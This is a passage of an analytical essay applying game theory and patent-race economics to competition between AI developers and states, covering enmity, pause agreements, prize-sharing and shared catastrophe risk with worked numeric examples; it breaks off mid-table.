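In a summary of the paper for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that leading AI labs regularly publish their capabilities yet still invest significantly in safety, "defying the predictions" of the earlier model. This investment is weak evidence against the earlier model, which predicts zero safety only when the top two teams are exactly level. Any lead allows some precautions. Testing the two models against each other would require comparing what the labs spend on safety with what full safety would cost,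 and nobody knows what full safety would cost.

Their historical evidence is also thin. They give one example for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. Their example of a large gap with private information is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the claim that a state is more likely to take risks if it wrongly believes it is behind. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

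Their example of rising decisiveness is more persuasive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on building one. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities is safest early on, when nobody is sure what works, and becomes riskier as that becomes clear.

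### Why there is no stag hunt

For any given µ, e and n, the no-information model has only one equilibrium in which all teams choose the same safety level. If µ is at least en, that level is full safety, and the game resembles harmony. If µ is lower, the teams choose less than full safety, and the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would prefer that all teams choose full safety, but each team would then cut its own safety level. Neither case resembles a stag hunt, where caution and recklessness are both self-sustaining.

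Roussel and colleagues note that two of the four regions in their model, "Safe Harmony" (where both states pause) and "Preemption" (where both race), match the findings of Armstrong and colleagues. They attribute the stag hunt in their model to two changes: states choose only between pausing and racing, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race.

The second change doesn't seem necessary, because a worse catastrophe can again be expressed as lower enmity. In the notation of Roussel and colleagues, the equivalent enmity, e, is W/(1 + C). A state that would lose everything by coming second (W = 1), but thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 4), has an e of 0.2.

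The first change is enough by itself. Take two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ at 1 and e at 0.8. If they can choose any level of safety, they end up at 0.625, with a 37.5% risk of disaster. Now suppose that they can choose only full safety or a safety level of 0.5. A team that races alone wins 87.5% of the time, and the payoffs are:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| R (both fully safe) | 0.60 |
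| T (racing alone) | 0.46 |
| P (both racing) | 0.30 |
| S (fully safe alone) | 0.21 |

This is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 39%, so full safety is even risk dominant. The danger and the rivalry are the same as before, but caution is now self-enforcing because, without the option of a small cut in safety, the only way to get ahead is too dangerous to be worth it. If the riskier option is instead a safety level of 0.85, which Roussel and colleagues use for racing, T rises to about 0.615 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

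So whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what the developers can do as well as what they want. A developer that can quietly shorten its safety testing by a week faces a different game from one that must either stop training or carry on. An agreement to halt a clearly defined activity may therefore be easier to sustain than an agreement to be careful, even if both sides want each equally. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice by arguing that governments decide in broad terms. They also concede that adding a third option, in which a state continues development but pays more attention to safety, would be more realistic.

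### Other limits

Under full safety, every team in the model keeps developing, but more slowly, which is closer to pacing than to a pause. The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by slowing down by a known amount. That may not be true after a warning that nobody knows how to act on, and a developer might have to stop and wait for a solution.

Teams in the model choose once, at the same time, so they cannot react to one another or stop and start again. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts to safety, each in response to the last, but the formulas don't describe this process. A team that could see a rival's first cut and threaten to match it might deter it. Later models, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), examine races that unfold over time.

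Bostrom (2017), one of the model's three authors, later argued that if a leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe, and a rival is less than six months behind, the leader can pause only by giving up its lead. He was writing about openness, and he distinguished announcing a capability, which tells rivals where they stand, from publishing methods or code, which also helps them catch up. The 2013 model includes only the first kind of openness. In the model's terms, the second kind shrinks Δ, and halving a lead smaller than e halves the leader's safety.

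The model also assumes that teams differ only in capability. Because they all have the same enmity and the same view of disaster, it can't show how a cautious developer responds to a reckless one. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In their model, a state that fears disaster more takes less care against a less fearful rival than against an equally fearful one.

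The cap on enmity is a smaller restriction. It excludes only teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it aside.

A more serious limitation is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. When two states have no information, µ and e both equal 1, and the race is perfectly decisive, giving the loser's safety equal weight raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

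This differs from the illustrative model because the two treat risk differently. In the illustrative model, a second racer adds danger that a developer could remove by pausing, which could make stopping alone worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead divide responsibility for a single risk between winner and loser, so each state controls less of it.

Finally, both models treat what teams know as fixed, whereas real developers decide what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can either publish it or stay silent. Publishing helps others prepare defences, but a rival may infer that the lab has made progress and speed up. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Under some conditions, paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings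 but also makes each warning more likely to accelerate the rival. If a lab's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, however, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk on balance, because it would stay silent if they didn't.

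## How much developers mind a rival winning

In the illustrative model, a single number for enmity determines how dangerous racing has to be before a developer would rather stop alongside its rival. But a developer can have several reasons to mind coming second, and an intervention that weakens one may not affect the others.

The most obvious reason for a developer to mind a rival winning is lost profit. A company may also dislike its rival's values and expect it to use a powerful AI for bad ends. It may fear being dominated, since whoever controls a superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Some of the people running these companies also have personal grudges against each other.

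Suppose a company's enmity is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from lost profit and 0.1 from fear of domination. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied could remove at most the 0.3, even if the winner shared out the whole prize. If it removed all 0.3, the company would rather pause with its rival than race alone whenever the accident risk was above 5%, down from 20%. If the whole 0.4 came from fear of domination, sharing the profits would leave that threshold at 20%.

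### Racing because the rival is less careful

A developer with no enmity may still race if it thinks its rival's AI is more likely to cause a disaster than its own. It would be content to let the rival win if it thought the two systems were equally safe.

Suppose neither of two developers minds who wins, but each puts its own accident risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%. Suppose also that a pause removes both risks. For each developer, a mutual pause is worth 1, racing alone is worth 0.9, and letting the rival race alone is worth 0.7. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the payoff is 0.8. This is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one half.

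More generally, if a developer puts its own risk at a and its rival's at b, the threshold is

p* = (b − a) / (b + a).

Only the ratio between the two risks matters. A developer that thinks its rival is twice as dangerous as itself should pause if it is more than one-third sure that the rival will pause too. If it thinks the rival is nine times as dangerous, it has to be more than 80% sure.

The two developers in the example can't both be right, since each thinks the other is three times as dangerous. Suppose they compared evidence and agreed that A's risk is 10% and B's is 30%. B would then pause whatever A did, because it would rather let A win (0.9) than compete (0.8). A, knowing this, would pause too, because a mutual pause is worth more to it than racing alone. So they race only because they disagree about who is safer, and testing each other's systems might settle that. The Information's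 *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that two leading companies came close to agreeing to do this.

Cooperation is less likely in this example if a developer expects its rival to stay careless after the pause. Suppose A thinks a pause would remove its own risk but leave B's at 30%. A mutual pause is then worth 0.85 to A, less than the 0.9 it gets from racing alone. If B thinks the same about A, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither minds who wins. A developer that considers its rival reckless by nature therefore has more reason to race than one that thinks its rival is rushing only because of the competition.

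People who want "their" side to win don't always say whether their reason is risk or hostility toward the other side. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reproduces a post by the physicist Max Tegmark about a camp that considers superintelligence inevitable and so wants its own company or country to build it first. Someone could hold that view because they distrust the other side's engineering, its politics, or both.

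In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive accepts a premise of the "safer hands" argument, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it (Amodei, 2026). But he says that the "Race to the Top" he favours means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

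### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The clearest written commitment to low enmity is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

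Taken at face value, the promise rules out racing for profit or out of personal rivalry. OpenAI can still race for the other motives if it decides that a rival isn't value-aligned, or if it believes the rival is less careful. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are about equally close, since it covers only a project that is ahead of OpenAI.

OpenAI kept its charter, including this clause, when it restructured in 2025, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the clause is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published that April. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than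 the charter's promise to stop competing and help another developer finish, but it is closer to a mutual pause.

### Owning part of a rival

Shareholdings could reduce the lost-profit part of enmity without anyone having to be generous. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic went public in November 2026. Both companies also develop their own AI. Microsoft also has a stake in Anthropic and owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

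Google's stake in Anthropic probably reduces its enmity only modestly. Suppose Google's enmity toward Anthropic is 0.5 and consists entirely of lost profit. If Anthropic wins, Google gets back 13.7% of what it would otherwise have lost, so its enmity falls to about 0.43. Google would then rather pause than race past a stopped Anthropic if the accident risk were above about 22%, down from 25%. Anthropic doesn't own part of Google, so it would still lose as much as before if Google won.

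Some investors hold shares in several developers and may hardly care which of them wins. The technology writer M.G. Siegler lists Amazon as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital, that have invested or planned to invest in both companies.

But these investors mostly don't decide whether a developer pauses. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and the founders' company was to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). An investor that doesn't mind which developer wins may also not want a pause. Nvidia, which agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, sells chips to many competing developers. It might not mind which of them came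 first, but a long pause could reduce its sales to all of them.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote

Private emails from OpenAI's early years are much more hostile than its charter. Some came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI published others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

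Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his worry about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They then raised the same concern about Musk himself, who was seeking control of a planned for-profit company. Colleagues, like companies or countries, can evidently fear being dominated by one another.

The emails also show other motives. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and wrote that it seemed to be "planning to go to war over this". Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions while negotiating over the new company.

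An email from Brockman in January 2018 is weaker evidence of low enmity than it looks. He wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. The first statement is true at any level of enmity, because everyone dies whoever causes the disaster. The slogan implies only that a rival's victory would be better than a disaster, which means that e is below 1. A developer with an e of 0.8 could agree with both and still race past a stopped rival at a 39% risk of disaster.

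The founders may also have been wrong about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, who worked there and reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about it "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*. He was defending his old employer and is hardly neutral. But a false belief about a rival can start a race as easily as a true one, because enmity depends on what a developer believes.

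Altman and Musk, too, had reasons to exaggerate in their emails. Altman was trying to interest Musk in a new project. When Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", he was also proposing a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, his car company.

### American and Chinese rivals

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't talk about other American companies as he does about authoritarian states, and wants to influence them by example and through legislation. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access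 to advanced chips.

An American company may have different reasons to mind losing to a domestic rival than to a Chinese one. If another American company wins, the loser may lose most of its customers, and its leaders may hate being beaten by people they used to work with. But its staff will still live under the same government and courts, which might restrain the winner. If a Chinese company wins, personal grudges matter less, and the American company might keep many of its customers at home. The fear of domination is likely to be greater, though, because no government has authority over both countries. Chinese developers presumably have similar fears about an American victory.

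Someone can dislike a rival's political system without fearing its rule. In a discussion of *China won't win the AI race*, one commenter argued that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic matter and might have little bearing on foreign policy. Someone who accepted that and worried mainly about domination would have a lower e, even if they still disliked the Chinese government's values.

Believing that AI is extremely important doesn't by itself increase enmity either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that people who expect AI to matter more should care more about the free world building it first. That is reasonable as a statement about the absolute stakes. But e compares a rival's victory with a disaster, and if AI is twice as important, both may be twice as bad. (The post goes on to argue that safety rules would have too small an effect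 on the race to matter.)

Even moderate enmity can justify large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. In the illustrative model, any enmity (e) above 0.2 makes it worthwhile to race past a stopped rival at a 10% risk. So an official could consider a Chinese victory far better than a disaster and still take that gamble.

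Surveys give a rough idea of how Americans feel about a Chinese victory. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than from fears about AI. If so, the worry is closer to enmity than to a belief that Chinese developers are careless, though the survey had no question directly about this.

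Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more mixed views. Only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Support was strongest among people aged 65 and over, at 56%, compared with 26% among those under 30.

A poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 offered a choice closer to the one in the model. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cost the United States its lead. This suggests that many voters would accept some risk of losing for greater safety, but doesn't show that they would accept defeat. In an earlier poll by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep the lead and slow China down.

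Estimating e would require knowing how people compare a rival's victory with a disaster, which none of these surveys measured. There also seems to be no survey of AI company staff on whose victory they would accept, though their views probably matter more than the public's.

### What developers reveal about their motives

Which motive a company mentions depends partly on its audience. In his essay for the public, Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states as a reason not to pause. Anthropic's filing for its share sale emphasizes competition more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Both motives may be real. A filing deserves some extra weight because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but the same penalties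 encourage them to list as many threats as possible.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words, but the motives behind them can be just as unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's company SpaceX had bought. The motive could be personal rivalry, but OpenAI's stated reason, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, is that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Distrust of this kind lowers p, the chance a developer gives to its rival keeping a promise, but doesn't necessarily raise e.

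Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A company might do that because losing bothers it less than it bothers its rivals, or because it fears accidents more.

Good evidence that a rival's system is safe would help show why a developer is racing. A developer racing only because it thought its rival careless would have no reason to continue, while one that couldn't bear to lose would carry on. OpenAI's commitment to its charter would be tested in the same way if the company judged a leading rival to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, because the charter would then require it to stop competing with that rival and help it.

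## Winner-take-all research races and the size of the prize

A company that minds losing only because it would miss out on the profit is in a position that economists began modeling in the late 1970s as a *patent race*. In these models, several firms work on the same invention, the first to finish gets the patent, and the others get nothing.

### A race with a random finish

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each pay for their research once, at the start. The date of discovery is uncertain, but spending more raises a firm's rate of discovery, meaning its chance per unit of time of making the invention if it hasn't done so yet. A firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

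Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms jointly. Part of what a firm gains by spending more is a chance of winning taken from its rivals, and it ignores their loss. If research has economies of scale at first, too many firms also join the race, because they keep entering until no profit is left. This calculation leaves out any benefit to the public beyond what the winner earns. If that benefit is large, the race could still be slower than is best for the public, even when it is faster than is best for the firms.

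In Loury's model, an extra rival makes each firm spend less, because each is less likely to win. Total effort still rises, so the invention arrives sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes the payments so that, apart from a fixed fee, firms pay for research continuously until somebody wins. Each firm then works harder when it has more rivals, partly because it pays for extra speed only while the race lasts, and more rivals make the race shorter.

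The two results conflict less than they seem to. As Vickers (1985) pointed out in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Loury's firms choose a total sum to spend, while Lee and Wilde's choose a rate of spending. A firm can spend faster when a rival joins and still expect to spend less overall, because the race ends sooner. AI developers have both kinds of cost. A company that has bought a data center has spent the money whether or not it wins, but it can stop renting chips once the race is over.

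### Why the gap between first and second matters

A simpler contest keeps Loury's rule for who wins and leaves out time. Two firms, A and B, spend x and y, and A wins with probability x/(x + y). The winner gets W and the loser gets L. A's expected profit is

L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x.

If A spends slightly more, its chance of winning rises at the rate y/(x + y)². It should keep adding money until the last unit brings in exactly one unit, which happens when

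(W − L) × y/(x + y)² = 1.

Since the firms are identical, x equals y in equilibrium, and each spends

x = (W − L)/4.

With a prize of 100 for the winner alone, each of two firms spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If the same 100 is split, with 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser, each spends only 5 and expects a profit of 45. When more firms compete for a winner-only prize of 100, each spends less but total spending rises, as in Loury's model. Three firms spend about 22 each, or 67 in total, and ten spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

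A larger prize makes firms spend more only if it widens the gap between winning and losing. If the winner got 1,060 and the loser 1,040, each firm would still spend 5. So the belief that AI will be worth trillions of dollars doesn't by itself explain a race to build it. Developers must also believe that coming second is worth much less than coming first.

The gap also determines which game the firms are playing. Suppose each can either hold back and spend 5, which is the counterpart of a pause, or race and spend 25:

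| | Winner 100, loser 0 | Winner 60, loser 40 |
|---|---|---|
| R (both hold back) | 45 | 45 |
| T (racing alone) | 58 | 32 |
| P (both race) | 25 | 25 |
| S (holding back alone) | 12 | 38 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony |

No gap in this contest produces a stag hunt, because a firm's best choice does not depend on whether its rival races. Racing raises the firm's chance of winning from 1/2 to 5/6 if the rival holds back, and from 1/6 to 1/2 if the rival races. Either way, the gain is 1/3 and racing costs 20, so racing pays only when the gap exceeds 60.

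Running costs like those in Lee and Wilde's model can produce a stag hunt. Suppose a firm that works steadily spends 10 a year and makes the discovery at an average rate of once a year, while a firm that sprints spends 50 a year and doubles that rate. The winner gets 60, the loser gets nothing, and both stop paying as soon as either succeeds. Sprinting raises a firm's chance of winning by about 17 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 10. It adds 11.7 to the firm's expected costs if the rival works steadily, but only 9.2 if the rival also sprints, because the race is then shorter. A firm therefore gains from sprinting only if its rival sprints too.

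In this example, the trust threshold is only one third, but the game is a stag hunt only when the prize is between 55 and 70. Below 55 it is a harmony game, and above 70 it is a prisoner's dilemma. So a research race can be a stag hunt even when the research is harmless, but if only the winner gets the prize and the prize is large enough, restraint is impossible to sustain without an enforcer.

### Close rivals and laggards

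In all these models the firms choose their effort once, so no firm is ever ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets firms build up experience and respond to each other. In its first example, the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stayed until the end. Even a tiny head start for one firm then makes the other give up immediately. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival, and the follower would have to quit at that point. The follower foresees this, so it doesn't start.

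That result holds only if the follower can't overtake. In another of their examples, firms advance in steps and can't see what their rival is doing in the current period. Each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Firms that are level take two steps, at least if the finish is close enough. If a firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader slows to one step at a time. A firm one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes takes two steps, so that the leader can't predict its move.

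Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 4 and a double step costs 12. Two firms that are both eight steps from the finish will take double steps all the way. Each spends 48 for an even chance of the patent and expects a profit of 2. A firm without a rival would take single steps and spend 32. Doubling the value of the patent doubles the distance over which level firms are sure to take double steps, from eight steps to 16, but it makes no difference when the follower is two steps behind.

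Vickers and Christopher Harris found that a leader needs a smaller lead to deter its rival if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. They also found that a side has a strategic advantage if it doesn't want the prize itself and only wants to stop the other from winning it. A developer that races mainly to keep AI out of a rival's hands may therefore be hard to drive out of the race.

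Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck to a race in which the competitors respond to each other. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random in a version of the step-by-step race in which each side could also learn from the other's research. Players made the most effort when level, less when ahead and the least when behind. But Zizzo (2002), in a paper also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model and found that leaders didn't invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and that a wider gap didn't turn the race into a monopoly. In Kassab and Xie's race, a given effort always brought the same progress, whereas in Zizzo's, progress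 depended partly on luck. AI research seems more like Zizzo's race, so it would be unwise to count on laggards giving up.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could agree to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If AI developers behave the same way, evenly matched companies might easily agree to a pause early on but struggle to keep to it once the prize looks close.

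### Does the AI prize go to one winner?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race to AGI is winner-take-all. In an ordinary patent race, he writes, the first firm gains market share, whereas the first developer of AGI would gain military, political and economic dominance and leave the second with approximately nothing. AGI could do mental work at almost no extra cost and design better versions of itself, so the first developer's lead would keep growing. The leader could also spend its revenue on more chips and staff. However, Tan's model assumes this winner-take-all payoff, and he supports the assumption mostly with other people's theory.

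*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which a short lead could become decisive. It begins with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but each advance speeds up the next, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A developer three months behind would be just halfway there when the leader finished. These numbers are assumptions, but they illustrate how a lead that matters little today could matter a great deal later.

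The market so far looks very different. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, the same tester ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

The commercial value of being first to a capability also fades quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Companies can also avoid paying a leading developer by using models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can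 download. The best of these are Chinese and only months behind the leading models.

This is good evidence against a winner-take-all market for today's AI products, but weaker evidence about whether the first company to build AGI would take everything. The rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Frequent changes at the top are also not entirely reassuring, because they mean the leaders are close together, which is when patent-race models predict the most effort.

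Vickers also studied sequences of patent races. Intense competition to sell the resulting products can make the leading firm more and more dominant, while milder competition can lead to firms repeatedly overtaking one another. AI companies have so far overtaken one another often, but that might not last if one advance made the next ones much easier for the company that had it.

Even a small chance of a decisive prize can drive a race. Suppose two developers believe their next system has a 90% chance of being just another product, worth 60 to the winner and 40 to the loser, and a 10% chance of deciding everything, worth 1,000 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The expected gap between winning and losing is then 118, and each spends about 30 in the simple contest, compared with 5 if neither believed in the decisive prize. A competitive market therefore won't calm the race unless it also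 leads developers to believe that a decisive prize is very unlikely.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. In the baseline, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would lengthen development from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest first would achieve more than 90% of that reduction, but removing it after making each lab count the danger it creates for the others would achieve less. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the risk from racing is 25% rather than 75%.

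These shares depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. He assumed racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then made the contest strong enough to explain that choice. Impatience and indifference to the others' losses weren't nearly enough to explain it by themselves. So the model suggests an exclusive prize is needed to explain reckless speed, but it isn't independent evidence that such a prize exists.

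Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. In practice, he notes, publication takes time and labs keep some research private. Partial openness might even speed labs up, because it narrows the lead while still leaving most of the prize to whoever finishes first.

Sharing the prize would avoid that problem. In the simple contest, if the winner gave 40 of its 100 to the loser, both firms would spend four fifths less. Tan also recommends sharing the prize, through arrangements such as the windfall clause, but sharing profits would again not reduce any fear of domination.

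### A prize that research can't destroy

Tan notes that in the older models, a firm can lose at most what it has invested. None of these models includes research that can cause a disaster for every firm, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also points out. Newer work, including *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds that danger.

In the older literature, the closest thing to a pause is a result by the economist Helen Weeds (2002), which Tan recounts. If a technology is uncertain enough, rivals may all put off investing in it. But each firm waits to protect its own money. If a rival goes ahead and fails, the firm that waited loses nothing and may learn something.

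A safety warning about AI is different because a rival's failure could ruin the developer that waited. The gain from racing therefore depends on what the rival does, unlike in the simple contest. As in the illustrative model, stopping may avert little danger unless the rival stops too, so restraint can be worthwhile only then, even if slowing down saves nobody any money.

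## Who bears the cost of an accident, and what a warning changes

In a paper first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Tan models the race to AGI on the assumption that one developer's mistake would ruin its rival too. He concludes that even an enormous potential disaster would not slow the race. This is right if each developer expects the other to go ahead regardless, but not if both might hold back.

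### How the disaster cancels out

Tan models a *preemption* race, in which whoever acts first takes the prize. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability d it goes wrong and costs each of them D, whichever of them deployed it. In the simplest version the second player gets none of the prize, so the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − d)V − dD − I
- Letting the other deploy first: −dD

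Both lines contain the expected cost of the disaster, dD, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever

V > I/(1 − d),

however large D is. But deploying first only has a positive expected payoff when

V > (I + dD)/(1 − d).

Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose deployment costs 10, the accident risk is 20% and a disaster would cost each player 200. The region then covers AGI values from 12.5 to 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, a player expects to lose 18 by deploying first and 40 by letting the other go first, so it deploys despite the expected loss.

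Doubling the harm from a disaster to 400 leaves the lower boundary at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 112.5, so a worse disaster widens the range of values at which players deploy at a loss. Tan thinks this fits 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up as experts were warning of catastrophe. A prisoner's dilemma would also fit, as would a deadlock between governments that didn't believe the experts.

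### What if the rival would wait?

Tan compares going first, which corresponds to T (racing alone), with going second, which corresponds to S (pausing alone). If both race and each is equally likely to go first, P is halfway between T and S. So P is greater than S exactly when going first is better than going second, and the harm from the disaster cancels out of both comparisons.

The same is true in the illustrative model, where P − S is (1 − d)e/2, which is positive for any enmity unless disaster is certain. But T − R is e/2 − d. The risk is subtracted here because a developer that races past a stopped rival creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

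Tan's equilibrium condition has no counterpart to R. He says that working out the value of waiting is a question for future research. Suppose that if neither player deploys, both get 0. His three thresholds (the third is the value at which the two players' combined payoff turns positive, 112.5 in the example) then divide the possible values of AGI into four games:

| Value of AGI | Game |
|---|---|
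| Below 12.5 | Harmony |
| 12.5 to 62.5 | Stag hunt |
| 62.5 to 112.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 112.5 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is the stag hunt. With AGI worth 40, the trust threshold is only 38%, so a player that sees a 50% chance of its rival waiting should wait too. A worse disaster enlarges the region by adding cases in which restraint could sustain itself. If AGI is worth 90, for example, making a disaster twice as bad turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of 63%.

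Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He finds that a more damaging nuclear war does deter a first strike, because a side that waits survives and the status quo continues. His formulas for the first strike and for the upper boundary of the suicide region are the same, and the two cases differ only in what he assumes happens to a side that waits.

Tan explains the assumption in reply to a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says the players in that paper can still choose whether to race, whereas in his game the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default". That may well be true, but it is a claim about p, the chance that the rival will stop. It can't support his further claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because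 they leave the payoffs unchanged, since a pause in a stag hunt can work without changing them.

He more or less grants this elsewhere. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader would go back to weighing the full harm of a disaster and would put safety first. He expects this caution to end when the rivals get close to deployment, because a player about to lose everything may gamble on an unsafe system.

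### Making the developer at fault pay

The cancellation also depends on both sides suffering equally. Suppose instead that an accident ruins only the developer that caused it and leaves the other free to finish safely. With e at 0.5 and d at 40%, the illustrative model gives:

| Who suffers | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Stag hunt |
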